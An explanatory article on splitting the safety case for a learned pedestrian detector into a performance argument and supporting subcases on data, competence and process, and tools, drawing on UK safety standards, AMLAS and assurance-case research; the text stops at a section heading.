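# Splitting the safety case for a machine-learning component: separate arguments for performance, data, competence and process, and tools

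## What a safety case is and where the idea of splitting it comes from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write one before a railway signal, a reactor control system or a military vehicle goes into service, and a regulator or another responsible person reads it and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A similar argument about another property, such as security, is usually called an assurance case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance for equipment projects, calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe.

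A safety case must be comprehensible because a reader who cannot find the weak step in a three-hundred-page argument cannot judge whether the system is safe, however much evidence supports the argument. Proposals to divide a safety case into separate arguments are a response to this problem.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Take an automated shuttle bus that carries passengers slowly around a university campus. (The shuttle is illustrative, and so are all its numbers.) Its makers want to show that the emergency brake is good enough. "The emergency brake is good enough" is a claim, a statement that the case sets out to support, and it is too vague for any test to settle. So they sharpen it, divide it into smaller claims, and put evidence under each of those. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers who use the claims-argument-evidence notation draw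 the result as a tree, which in words looks like this:

- Claim 1: the emergency brake is good enough for the shuttle's route.
  - Argument: replace "good enough" with a requirement that someone can measure.
  - Side claim: the shuttle's sensors report obstacles from more than 4 metres away.
  - Claim 2: with a full load, the brake stops the shuttle from 15 km/h within 4 metres on every surface of the route.
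    - Argument: divide the claim by type of surface.
    - Side claim: the route has only dry and wet tarmac.
    - Claim 3: the brake does so on dry tarmac. Evidence: the record of 200 stops on a dry test track.
    - Claim 4: the brake does so on wet tarmac. Evidence: the record of 200 stops on a wet test track.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety cases for autonomous systems, allow five kinds of argument step in such a tree. "Concretion" makes a vague property precise, "decomposition" divides a claim, and "evidence incorporation" attaches a test record to a claim. The fourth kind replaces a claim about one object, such as the brake on the production vehicle, with a claim about an equivalent object, such as the brake on the test vehicle. The fifth reaches a claim by calculation or proof.

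Each step is valid only under certain conditions, which the side claims state. If the route turned out to include a cobbled square, claims 3 and 4 could both be true and claim 2 false. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their own diagrams often leave out the side claims to save space, but they add that anyone writing a real case has to write them down and justify them. Much of what makes a test believable is in side claims, such as that the measuring equipment worked, that the testers followed the procedure, and that the record belongs to this brake and not to last year's.

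Suppose a reviewer notices that all 200 wet stops used new brake pads. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or an argument step. It is an "undercutting" defeater because it gives a reason for doubt without showing that the brake fails. A recorded stop of 5 metres would be a "rebutting" defeater, because it is a reason to believe that the claim is false. The team writing the case adds the defeater to the tree and answers it, perhaps with another hundred stops on worn pads. As the tree grows, some branches become large enough to stand alone. If the quality of the pads came to depend on a long account of one factory, the team could make that account a subcase, a part with its own top claim, argument and evidence that the rest of the case can cite.

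Many safety engineers draw the same sort of tree in another notation, the goal structuring notation, where a claim is a "goal", an argument step is a "strategy" and an item of evidence is a "solution". This notation also has boxes for context and assumptions. A safety case can be split in the same way in either notation.

### A component that learned from examples

The shuttle also has a pedestrian detector, a trained neural network that takes input from a front camera and reports pedestrians to the software that drives the vehicle. An encounter is one person coming close enough to the shuttle's path to matter, and a miss is a failure to report that person in time for the shuttle to stop. The miss rate is the share of encounters that end in a miss, and the illustrative requirement is that it be at most 1 in 1,000.

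If the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians a day, a detector at the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 will miss one person every five days on average. The safety case for the whole vehicle therefore has to explain what protects that person, perhaps the low speed and a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. For the detector, the case has to show that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

Engineers could write a specification for the software that applies the brake and check the code against it, but nobody can write one that defines what a pedestrian looks like. Bloomfield and colleagues say engineers use machine learning to recognise objects in live images because "no detailed specification for object identification is possible". This also means an assessor doesn't have the document they would normally check the result against.

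The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the correct functioning of a learned component as specified by its data. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Between examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component responds smoothly, so that an input lying between two training examples should produce a response between their labels. The report warns that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption.

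An engineer also cannot open the network and find the part that handles people in wheelchairs. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that a requirement will often be traceable only to the entire network or a broad set of training data. The network may have learned the wrong thing, too. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on snow in the background to identify bears. A pedestrian detector could similarly learn to associate people with pavements, and then do well on any test footage from streets that have them.

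The National Academies found that the available methods of formal proof cover only narrow kinds of disturbance to an image and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. But a test result for the detector also depends on the people who labelled the pedestrians in the footage, the program that matched the detector's reports to those labels, and the choice of which mornings and streets to film. If the labellers overlooked a pedestrian, the test won't count the detector's failure to report that pedestrian. The safety case needs to deal with all of this and also argue for the miss rate, and when both are in one tree, an assessor can lose track of the argument for the miss rate.

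### From backing evidence to a separate argument

British regulators ran into a version of this problem with ordinary software in the 1990s, when they began to move away from telling suppliers how to be safe. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), written by staff from the Civil Aviation Authority and the London safety consultancy Adelard, explains the change using the example of a cliff edge. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over, by whatever means the owner chooses. The paper finds several faults in prescriptive rules. They preserve the engineering practice of the year they were written, and after an accident they leave the blame with the regulator, although the legal duty belongs to the company that runs the service. The drawback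 of goal-based rules is that a supplier may submit any kind of evidence from any industry's standards, and the regulator has to decide what is enough.

The Civil Aviation Authority produced SW01 for air traffic software. It was still a draft when Penny and colleagues described it, and is now part of the authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). The 2019 document defines two complementary forms of evidence. Direct evidence comes from an activity, or from behaviour of the software, that is "directly related to the claim being made". Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is "both credible and soundly based". Penny and colleagues had defined direct evidence slightly more narrowly, as direct measurement of the product or of a representation of its design. Their definition suits a trained component. The detector's hits and misses on test footage are direct evidence,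 and the training records of the people who labelled the footage are backing evidence.

Whether a piece of evidence is direct or backing depends on the claim it supports, as the authority's own worked example illustrates. The claim in that example is that a set of test results applies to a known version of the source code. The direct evidence is that every item carries a unique number, under a version-control system that reviewers have checked. The backing evidence includes audits of those numbers and of the reviews, and the pedigree of the version-control system. The version numbers are direct evidence here because the claim is about versions, but they could only be backing evidence for a claim about behaviour, since they have no bearing on whether the software behaves safely. Similarly, an audit of the labels is backing evidence for the detector's miss rate but direct evidence that the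 labels are accurate. An author can therefore move the audit out of the performance argument, the part of the case that argues how often the component fails, and build a proper subcase around it.

Data, people and tools all appear in the SW01 guidance on backing evidence. Its fifteen items for testing include that the tests should be representative of the demands the software will face in service, that the test tools should have been validated to a suitable level, and that the testing should be independent of the design work. For evidence from design analysis, the Civil Aviation Authority looks for adequately qualified and experienced staff. The depth it expects rises through five levels with the safety importance of the requirement. For example, a statement that the test tools have been validated is enough at level 1, but there should be a report at level 3. This is guidance, and a supplier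 may propose another method. For every claim, the authority wants direct and backing evidence "combined into an argument", so SW01 did not split the safety case either.

Defence procurement made a similar change a few years later. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, dates this change to Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence released in January 2005. Earlier rules had mandated particular processes, but suppliers now had to justify their systems in safety cases with explicit arguments. Issue 3 was an interim standard, and Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), removed that label and clarified the text. The standard has since reached Issue 8.

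Issue 4 gave suppliers a duty but little advice on how to meet it. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues mention the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software were safe. The ministry therefore paid a group at the University of York to write a standard of best practice (the "SoBP" of the title), and the group finished a first version in August 2009. Under this version, a software safety argument should show four things: that the safety requirements are the right ones, that the software meets them, that engineers can trace them through the design, and that the software and its development have the basic qualities a reader needs before trusting the evidence ("software quality").

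The York group also used the term "assurance deficit" for any uncertainty or lack of information that reduces justified confidence in a claim. Some deficits are almost inevitable, so the group recommended that developers weigh the cost of closing each one against its effect on the safety argument, much as British safety law requires them to weigh the cost of reducing a risk. The guidance came with five reusable argument patterns, one of which was already an argument about whether the software safety argument is sufficient.

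Two members of that group, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly, went further in 2011 with John Knight and Patrick Graydon of the University of Virginia. Their paper, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, describes a common practice of putting everything that might bear on safety into a single argument. The argument grows large, writers leave out necessary parts without anyone noticing and add irrelevant ones "just in case", and reviewers struggle to see where the support is weak. The paper notes that Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod had highlighted many of the same problems. It proposes two linked arguments instead: a safety argument that covers only the system and its hazards, and a confidence argument that explains why the safety argument's steps and evidence should be trusted. The confidence argument would address, for instance, the possibility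 that a test report is misleading because the testers ran the wrong version of the software or because something corrupted the results before analysis.

It is less certain how well this works in practice. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method on a hypothetical insulin pump and report "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller core, but they did not compare reviewers who had a split case with reviewers who had a single one. Their diagnosis does fit the ministry's own ranking of arguments. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks formal proof and repeatable measurement highest, followed by statistics and then independent review. It ranks arguments from the process followed and the competence of the staff lowest, and treats them as indirect. Engineers' qualifications are poor evidence that a shuttle will stop for pedestrians, but much better evidence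 that their test report can be trusted. An author who keeps these two uses apart is less likely to present qualifications as direct evidence of safety.

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, who had co-written the 2001 paper on SW01, later applied a split of this kind to machine learning with Gareth Fletcher, Luke Hinde, Philippa Ryan and Heidy Khlaaf. In February 2021 they finished a 135-page report for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The report was meant to provide templates, ready-made outlines of an argument, for the safety cases of autonomous systems with machine-learning components. Developers would fill them in, and regulators would use them to review the remaining risks. They had in mind a transport vehicle on reasonably well-managed ground and a surveillance drone. In the summer of 2020 they held two workshops at which people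 from the ministry, from Dstl and from outside looked for defeaters.

One template covers a sensor that classifies objects in a camera feed, similar to the shuttle's pedestrian detector. In its first form, the results of real and simulated trials are in the same tree as claims about the algorithm, data, staff, process and tools. For the sensor's reliability, the template moves the data, staff competence, engineering process and trust in tools into a separate subcase.

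Part of the reason for such a move is to avoid repetition. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that the trustworthiness of evidence may be a general issue for many parts of a case, and that where those parts share the same arguments for it, one separate top-level claim can cover them all. They also see a risk of regress, since evidence about evidence must itself be trusted. For the sensor, they give the more specific reason that putting the supporting matters in their own subcase lets an assessor "focus on the key evidence" for the learned component's reliability. The assessor needs to know that reliability to judge whether the system is safe, and the figures are already difficult to work with because measures from benchmarks, simulations and road trials are hard to compare and combine.

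## Deciding what stays in the performance argument and what moves out

The finished safety case for the shuttle's pedestrian detector may contain hundreds of claims. Its authors have to decide whether each one belongs in the performance argument or in a supporting subcase on data, on competence and process, or on tools. The number of pedestrians the detector missed in its final test clearly belongs in the performance argument, and the labellers' training certificates clearly belong in a supporting subcase. A claim such as "the test footage covers every kind of weather on the route" is harder to place, because it is about data but the miss rate means little without it.

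### How the Adelard template divides the case

Bloomfield and colleagues begin their template for a learned sensor by setting aside the requirements that have nothing to do with learning. These cover temperature, humidity, electrical supply and acceptable behaviour when the hardware fails. They go into a separate branch because engineers already have bench tests for them. The waterproof housing of the shuttle's camera would go there too. The remaining claim is that the learned component recognises objects well enough.

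Two branches support this claim, one based on real and simulated trials and the other on how the developers built the component. The development branch covers the suitability of the algorithm, the adequacy of the data, the quality of the training process, and trust in the platform and tools. A side claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "extremely important and technically challenging", has to justify how the team combines the two branches. They suggest that the development record can supply the team's prior confidence, which is its degree of belief in the performance claim before it counts the final tests, and that the trials then confirm or change this belief.

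Bloomfield and colleagues develop some of the four parts further than others. For the algorithm, a team would justify both the general type of network and its particular layers, using journal papers and earlier operating experience. For the training process, it would show that it defined an adequate process, that competent staff followed it, and that it produced the right results. This last claim is ambiguous, and if "the right results" means a detector that finds pedestrians, it belongs in the performance argument. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that tools need "a sub-case in its own right".

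An assessor who wants to know the miss rate still has to read both branches. For the sensor's reliability, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore split the case again and move the supporting matters into a separate subcase. They caption the resulting diagram "Performance focus given suitable process, algorithm, data". The word "given" marks the performance argument as conditional, and an author who quotes its conclusion without the condition claims more than the case supports.

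Making this second cut requires searching both the development branch and the trials branch, claim by claim. Bloomfield and colleagues list eighteen defeaters for the sensor, and five of them bear on the trials. Two of those five, flaws in the test equipment and flaws in the test process, concern tools and process. Moving only the development branch would leave them in the performance argument.

### A rule for placing each claim

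In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating the safety argument from the confidence argument and gave a test for whether a claim belongs in the safety argument. Everything in the safety argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard, and every claim must be about the system, its parts, or their properties. A document from development, such as a test report, can appear only as evidence or context.

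The hazard is that the shuttle hits a pedestrian, which happens when the detector misses the person and the driving software therefore does not brake. The detector's miss rate is part of this causal chain, but the testers' qualifications are not, because a poorly qualified tester cannot cause a miss and can only mislead people about how often misses happen.

Machine learning makes the rule harder to apply because a wrong label in the training footage can teach the detector to ignore people with umbrellas, and so can be one of the causes of a collision. If causation were the only criterion, the whole account of the training data would return to the performance argument. But the rule also requires the cause to be a part of the shuttle or a property of a part, and the footage is neither. A good final test measures whatever effect the training data had on the detector, so an author can leave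 the data out of the performance argument as long as the test includes enough people with umbrellas to reveal the problem. This also answers the objection that training data plays the role that a specification and source code play in ordinary software, where nobody would call claims about source code indirect.

The material that moves out still has to support something in particular. Hawkins and colleagues attach each piece of the confidence argument at an assurance claim point, which they draw as a small black rectangle on a link in the tree. There are three places for one:

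- **An inference.** The shuttle team argues that the miss rate is low enough because it is low enough by day, at dusk and in rain. The confidence argument explains why these conditions cover the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the detector is meant to work.
- **A context.** The team cites a document that describes the route. The confidence argument explains why this is the right document and why its contents are correct.
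- **An item of evidence.** The team cites the final test report. The confidence argument explains why the report is trustworthy and why this kind of test suits the claim.

At each point, the confidence argument includes reasons for belief, the doubts that remain, and the reasons those doubts are acceptable. In the authors' insulin pump example, one doubt is that a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. They accept this doubt because nobody has reported such faults in the program and tests on the pump itself would probably reveal an error in the document.

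Hawkins and colleagues separate the trustworthiness of evidence from its appropriateness, and note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. It is easier to show that nobody altered the detector's test log than that forty mornings of footage are a fair sample of a year. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, develops the same approach. It uses a mark on the link to the claim for whether the evidence suits that claim, and a separate mark on the evidence itself for whether anyone should believe it.

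Picardi, Paterson and colleagues applied the 2011 approach to a learned model in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Their pattern has six assurance claim points: the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. Separating development data from test data is useful because they support the case in different ways. The example confidence argument for the model includes the claim that the model performs as required, supported by a performance report from development. Under a strict reading of the 2011 rule, this claim is about the system and belongs in the safety argument. A team that copies the pattern should at least check that it does not count the same test results in both arguments.

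Hawkins and colleagues want a strict rule because of seven faults they see in arguments that mix the two kinds of material:

- The argument becomes large and unwieldy, because authors admit anything with a possible bearing on safety.
- Both kinds of argument are poorly prepared, because gaps in either are harder to spot.
- Authors omit necessary elements, whose absence goes unnoticed in the volume.
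- The argument loses its connection to risk.
- Authors include unnecessary material without explaining its relevance.
- The argument is difficult to build, and its weaknesses are easy to overlook.
- The argument is difficult to review.

Suppose the detector's tree contains the labelling company's quality certificate, six papers about the type of network, the version-control policy and the results of the final test. If the test had no footage from dusk, an author or reviewer could miss the gap among forty other boxes, but it would be obvious on a page of test results alone. Hawkins and colleagues do not show how often such faults occur.

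### Two jobs for a supporting subcase

A supporting subcase can make the test results trustworthy. It can also give people a reason to expect a good detector before they see any results. Bloomfield and colleagues want to trust the tools so that they can trust the evidence the tools produce, and they treat the development record as a source of prior belief. They do not sort their supporting claims by these two purposes, but anyone writing a safety case should, because the two kinds of failure have different consequences.

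The miss rate from the final test is wrong if the scoring program, which compares the detector's reports with the labels, counts a pedestrian as detected even when the report comes too late for the shuttle to stop. More testing with that program would repeat the error. If the scoring program works but the people who designed the network had never built a network before, the team has less reason to expect a good detector, but the final test result is just as reliable, and more testing can make up for the low prior confidence.

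A single fault can also damage both the training data and the test data. Suppose one company labels the footage for both, and its staff often overlook people in dark coats at dusk. The training labels then teach the detector to ignore these people, and the test labels leave them out of the count of encounters. The detector performs worse as a result, and the test does not reveal this. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share an underlying weakness, as they do here. The safety case author should write one claim about the training labels and another about the test labels, with separate evidence for each, and record that the same company produced both.

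Claims that make the final test trustworthy attach to the test report, while claims that add to prior confidence attach to the step where the team combines that confidence with the test results. If the team relies on the test alone, the performance argument has no such step, and claims about prior confidence have nothing to attach to. The designers' degrees would then have no place in the case for the miss rate, because Hawkins and colleagues exclude general "confidence raising" material from the confidence argument as well as from the safety argument.

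### Sorting ten claims about the detector

The template and the 2011 rule together give a procedure that an author can apply to one claim at a time:

1. Ask whether the claim is about the learned function. If it would matter just as much for a camera without a neural network, put it in the hardware part of the case.
2. Ask whether it describes how the detector behaves, or how often it fails, in stated conditions. If it does, keep it in the performance argument.
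3. Otherwise, find the inference, context or item of evidence in the performance argument that would be weaker if the claim were false, and mark that point. If there isn't one, delete the claim.
4. Decide whether the claim makes a test result trustworthy or adds to prior confidence. If it does both, write two claims.
5. Put the support in the subcase on data, on competence and process, or on tools. If the claim is about whether the evidence suits the performance claim, leave a one-line side claim in the performance argument.

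The table applies this procedure to ten illustrative claims.

| Claim | Where it goes | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the final test. | Performance argument | The claim about the miss rate |
| 2. The camera works from −10 to 40 °C. | Hardware part of the case | The camera's own requirements |
| 3. Two people labelled each test video separately, and a third settled any differences. | Data subcase | Trust in the final test |
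| 4. The training footage includes people in wheelchairs and people pushing bicycles. | Data subcase | Prior confidence |
| 5. The people who tested the detector had no part in training it. | Competence and process subcase | Trust in the final test |
| 6. This type of network has worked well in other vehicles. | Competence and process subcase | Prior confidence |
| 7. The scoring program counts late reports as misses. | Tools subcase | Trust in the final test |
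| 8. The final test covers the light, weather and people found on the route. | Side claim in the performance argument, with support in the data subcase | The step from the test to the route |
| 9. The model on the shuttle's computer misses no more people than the model on the developers' computer. | Performance argument, with some support in the tools subcase | The step from the tested model to the installed one |
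| 10. Simulated pedestrians are realistic enough for the simulation results to count. | Side claim in the performance argument, with support in the tools subcase | The step from simulation to the road |

Claim 2 is easy to place as long as it is only about the camera. If cold weather also makes the images grainy, "the detector misses no more people at −10 °C than at 20 °C" is a separate claim that stays in the performance argument.

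Claim 6 does not clearly belong in any of the three subcases, since none of them is about algorithms. The competence and process subcase is a reasonable place for it, because the developers chose the network and should be able to justify that choice.

The test coverage in claim 8 is the hardest to place. The performance argument needs it, but a literal reading of the 2011 rule would move it out, because it describes a set of videos and not the shuttle. Hawkins and colleagues list imperfect coverage among the reasons why testing may fail to support a claim, next to corrupted results and testers who ignore the procedure. Coverage differs from the other two because it matters even when the test result is sound. If the test log is intact and the labels are right, the assessor can believe that the detector missed 1 in 2,000 people in the test. To conclude anything about the route, the assessor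 also has to believe that the test resembles the route. The one-line side claim keeps that step in the performance argument, while the tables of weather, light levels and types of pedestrian go into the data subcase.

Claim 9 arises because developers often have to convert a model before it can run on a small computer in a vehicle. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss such a conversion for a stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The converted network stores its weights less precisely, which may make it perform worse, so the authors call for rerunning the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware. The new results belong in the performance argument because they are direct evidence of how the product behaves. Evidence that the conversion program works correctly belongs in the tools subcase, though a team that runs the whole final test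 on the shuttle's own computer hardly needs it.

The side claim in claim 10 about the realism of the simulated pedestrians stays in the performance argument, because their realism affects whether a simulation is a suitable test. The records of how engineers checked the simulator can move out.

### One subcase or three

Bloomfield and colleagues refer to "a separate subcase" for all the supporting matters when they make their second split. But they say earlier that tools need their own subcase, which suggests several subcases, and they do not settle how many there should be.

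A single subcase takes less work to write. The author has only one dependency to state in the performance argument, and doesn't have to decide whether the training of labellers belongs under data or competence. Every boundary between subcases also adds work. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to record what each part of a case needs from the others and what they all assume, and to check that the assumptions are compatible. For the shuttle, the data subcase might define an encounter as a person within ten metres of the vehicle, while the scoring program uses eight. The miss rate would then be wrong even if each subcase were sound on its own.

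The single subcase would need a broad top claim, such as "the supporting matters are adequate". If a reviewer finds a fault in the scoring program, the whole claim becomes doubtful, and the assessor can't tell from it whether the doubt affects the test results, the prior confidence, or both. Three narrower claims make it easier to see which is affected.

The parts also change at different times and have different owners. The shuttle's developers might retrain the detector every few months with new footage, while the test team stays the same for years. The toolchain (the software and hardware that label data and train, convert, run and test the model) might also serve the company's other products. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group finds that extra boundaries help most where authors expect frequent change, because they limit how much of the rest of the case has to change. Boundaries have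 little value between parts that need only modest assurance and rarely change.

For the shuttle, three subcases are worth the effort, and a tools subcase that can be cited for several products probably saves the most work. For a component that a small team trains once, for a use where failure does little harm, one subcase with three headings would be enough. Either way, the labellers' training should be covered in one place, perhaps under competence, and the argument about labels can refer to it there.

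A team that chooses three subcases should not have every document cite the exact version of every other, because a new version of the data subcase would then force new versions of all the others. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests a separate index that lists the current versions, so that a change in one document requires an update only to that document and the index.

### Dividing the argument by stage of development

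The University of York's AMLAS method organises the argument by stage of development instead of by subject. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) introduced the method, and Paterson and colleagues describe it with a worked example. The six stages are scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the team carries out the required activities, keeps the required records, and uses them to fill in an argument pattern.

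In the worked example, the team starts from what the vehicle needs. The detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres. The team translates this and two other requirements into a target for the learned model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false reports and errors of position. The team then sets requirements for the data, trains many candidate models, and chooses among them with an internal test. It tests the chosen model on verification data, kept separate from development, only after making this choice. Finally, it installs the model in the vehicle, tests it again and monitors it in use.

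Part of the resulting argument is structured like the Adelard split. The central claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements. Verification evidence supports it directly, while the arguments about data and learning attach at assurance claim points. But Paterson and colleagues keep two claims about the test next to the test results: that the test data is sufficient, and that the test platform is representative of the real one. Their pattern also keeps coverage in the main argument, although it leaves the supporting justification there too.

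AMLAS has no stage for competence or tools. In the worked example, the training of labellers is evidence that the data is accurate. The 2021 guidance mentions that a simulator might need separate assurance or approval, similar to the qualification of software tools in aviation. A company that uses one toolchain for five components would have to decide where to argue that the toolchain works.

Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates, along with other proposals, for not explaining how to connect safety work and machine-learning development to the structure of the argument. This is largely fair. Bloomfield and colleagues offer defeaters and possible answers to them, but AMLAS gives more help to a developer who needs to know what to record next. The criticism is not a reason to reject the split, because a team could follow the AMLAS stages and then arrange the results by subject.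 The records from the data stage would go into the data subcase, the log of decisions about the model into the competence and process subcase, and the verification results into the performance argument.

AMLAS therefore suits a team that has yet to build its component and needs to know which evidence to collect. Dividing by subject is more convenient when an assessor has to judge one critical figure, or when several components share data, staff or tools. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alarm. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case. The method mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. An AMLAS safety case also has to be part of a wider case for the whole system, because a detector can meet all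 its requirements in a vehicle that is unsafe for other reasons.

### Separating risk, confidence and conformance

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group builds on the 2011 paper and recommends three connected arguments. The risk argument has the same entry rule as the 2011 safety argument. The confidence argument may address only elements of the other two. The conformance argument gives the reasons why the system meets a particular standard or regulation, and it must not include a claim that the risk is low enough.

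The conformance argument is the new element, and it holds evidence that standards often require but that reveals little about performance. Suppose the campus authority will only license the shuttle if its makers follow a named standard for road vehicles, and the standard requires a written plan for testing. The makers have to show that the plan exists, but its existence reveals little about the detector's miss rate. If they put it in the performance argument, it may look like evidence that the detector is safe. In a conformance argument, the makers go through the standard's requirements in turn and cite the test plan from the competence and process subcase without repeating it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that standards often need interpretation, and that a written argument lets a reviewer check whether the makers have met the intent of a requirement or only its wording.

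If the safety case is split into risk, confidence and conformance arguments, the subcases on data, competence and process, and tools would all belong in the confidence argument, as long as each of their claims supports something definite. This split is most useful when a customer or regulator demands compliance with a standard as well as evidence of safety. If nobody demands compliance, the safety case can omit the conformance argument.

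### Whether separation hides weak foundations

Under any of these schemes, a tidy performance argument may be too persuasive. An assessor might read ten clear pages, see a miss rate of 1 in 2,000, and never open the data subcase, where it is recorded on page 60 that nobody checked the labels on the dusk footage. In a single tree, the assessor would at least have come across the labels on the way to the result. Modular cases hide detail on purpose. In an example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an argument about a process keeps the competence of the process's users out of sight of the main argument to make the latter easier to read.

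Hawkins and colleagues reply that the two arguments must be separate but linked. Wherever the performance argument depends on something outside itself, a visible mark leads to a particular claim. For the detector, the mark on the final test report would lead to "the labels on the test footage are accurate", not to the front page of the data subcase. If the dusk labels are unchecked, that claim has an unanswered defeater, and the safety case should show it as open beside the test result. The assessor then learns of the problem without reading sixty pages. In a single tree, the assessor might miss the doubt about the labels because it could be in any one of several hundred boxes.

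The reply depends on the marks being complete, but the published advice doesn't ensure that they are. Hawkins and colleagues accept that in a large case it may be impractical to write a confidence argument for every step, and they recommend giving priority to the steps that matter most for reducing risk. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group agrees, and adds that a step without a confidence argument doesn't need a mark. A reader then can't tell whether the authors judged an unmarked step safe or forgot it. Both groups warn authors to be careful about what they omit, but neither asks them to record each omission.

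Such a record would take little effort to keep. The shuttle team could list every inference, context and item of evidence in the performance argument, and write next to each either the claim that supports it or a sentence explaining why it needs no support. For some, "Arithmetic on two numbers, checked by hand" would be enough. An assessor could then start by asking about any entries left blank.

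## Writing the performance argument

With the supporting matters in subcases of their own, the performance argument for the pedestrian detector fits on one page:

- Claim 1: the detector finds pedestrians well enough for the shuttle's route.
  - Argument: replace "well enough" with a requirement that a test can settle.
  - Side claim: a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough for the safety case of the whole vehicle.
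  - Claim 2: in its operating domain, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters.
    - Argument: infer the miss rate on the route from the result of the final test.
    - Side claim: the encounters in the test are representative of the route.
    - Side claim: the encounters are independent of one another.
    - Side claim: the model on the shuttle performs as well as the model in the test.
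    - Claim 3: the detector missed nobody in 2,995 encounters. Evidence: the final test report.

Marks on the test report refer the reader to claims in the supporting subcases. Most of the remaining work is defining a miss, choosing evidence that shows how many misses occurred, and deciding how many encounters are enough.

### A claim that a test can settle

Claim 2 needs definitions because two testers could watch the same footage and disagree about whether the detector missed someone. The shuttle stops from 15 km/h within 4 metres. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the shuttle travels another 2 metres before it starts to slow. With a metre to spare, the detector has to report a person who is still 7 metres away.

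The team can therefore define an encounter as starting when someone in or near the shuttle's path comes within 10 metres. At full speed, the shuttle covers the next 3 metres in about 0.7 seconds, or 14 frames of video at 20 frames a second. To avoid braking for every flicker in the image, the driving software reacts only when the detector has found a person in three frames in a row. If the detector hasn't done so by the 7-metre mark, the encounter is a miss. The team excludes people who step out closer than 7 metres, because no detector could help them. The vehicle's safety case has to deal with them separately.

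The limit of 1 in 1,000 also comes from the vehicle's safety case. Hawkins (2025) derives such a limit for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He calculates the acceptable chance of missing any one sign from the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles and the number it will meet in that distance. The choice of limit matters. In the traffic model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), accidents were visibly more likely when perception failed 1 time in 1,000 than when it failed 1 time in 10,000.

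A detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss anyone, but it would keep the shuttle from moving. The team therefore also needs a claim about false alarms, tested with the same settings as the claim about missed pedestrians. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a phantom object that stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds.

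### Why the usual scores are not miss rates

Developers usually score a detector image by image. Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real pedestrians. A recall of 0.999 means that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 appearances in images, not 1 in 1,000 people, because one person appears in many images.

Two detectors with the same recall of 0.5 can miss very different numbers of encounters. Suppose one detector finds each pedestrian in every second frame of the 14. It never finds anyone in three frames in a row, so it misses every encounter. The other finds nobody in the first seven frames and everyone in the last seven, so it misses no encounters.

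Mean average precision is even further from a miss rate. A detector gives each report a confidence score, and its users choose a threshold above which they accept reports. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds. It also depends on how much the detector's box around a person must overlap the labelled box for the report to count as correct. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. On COCO, a widely used public collection of labelled images, mean average precision averages the results for required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

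However, the shuttle will run at one threshold and will brake for a person whether or not the box fits well. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box 41% too large in both directions has the same overlap as a correctly sized box shifted 18% in both. They conclude that such averages are for comparing algorithms and provide limited information about how well a particular configuration performs.

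The position of an error also matters. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) explains that a missed pedestrian in or near the drivable area can require a different response from an error in an otherwise empty scene. Averaging over images gives both errors the same weight.

Hawkins nevertheless gives his stop-sign detector the same target as the AMLAS example, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. He acknowledges that someone must then justify why this threshold satisfies the safety requirements behind it. The shuttle team can avoid that task by using mean average precision to choose between candidate networks and basing the safety claim on counts of encounters.

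### Four layers of evidence

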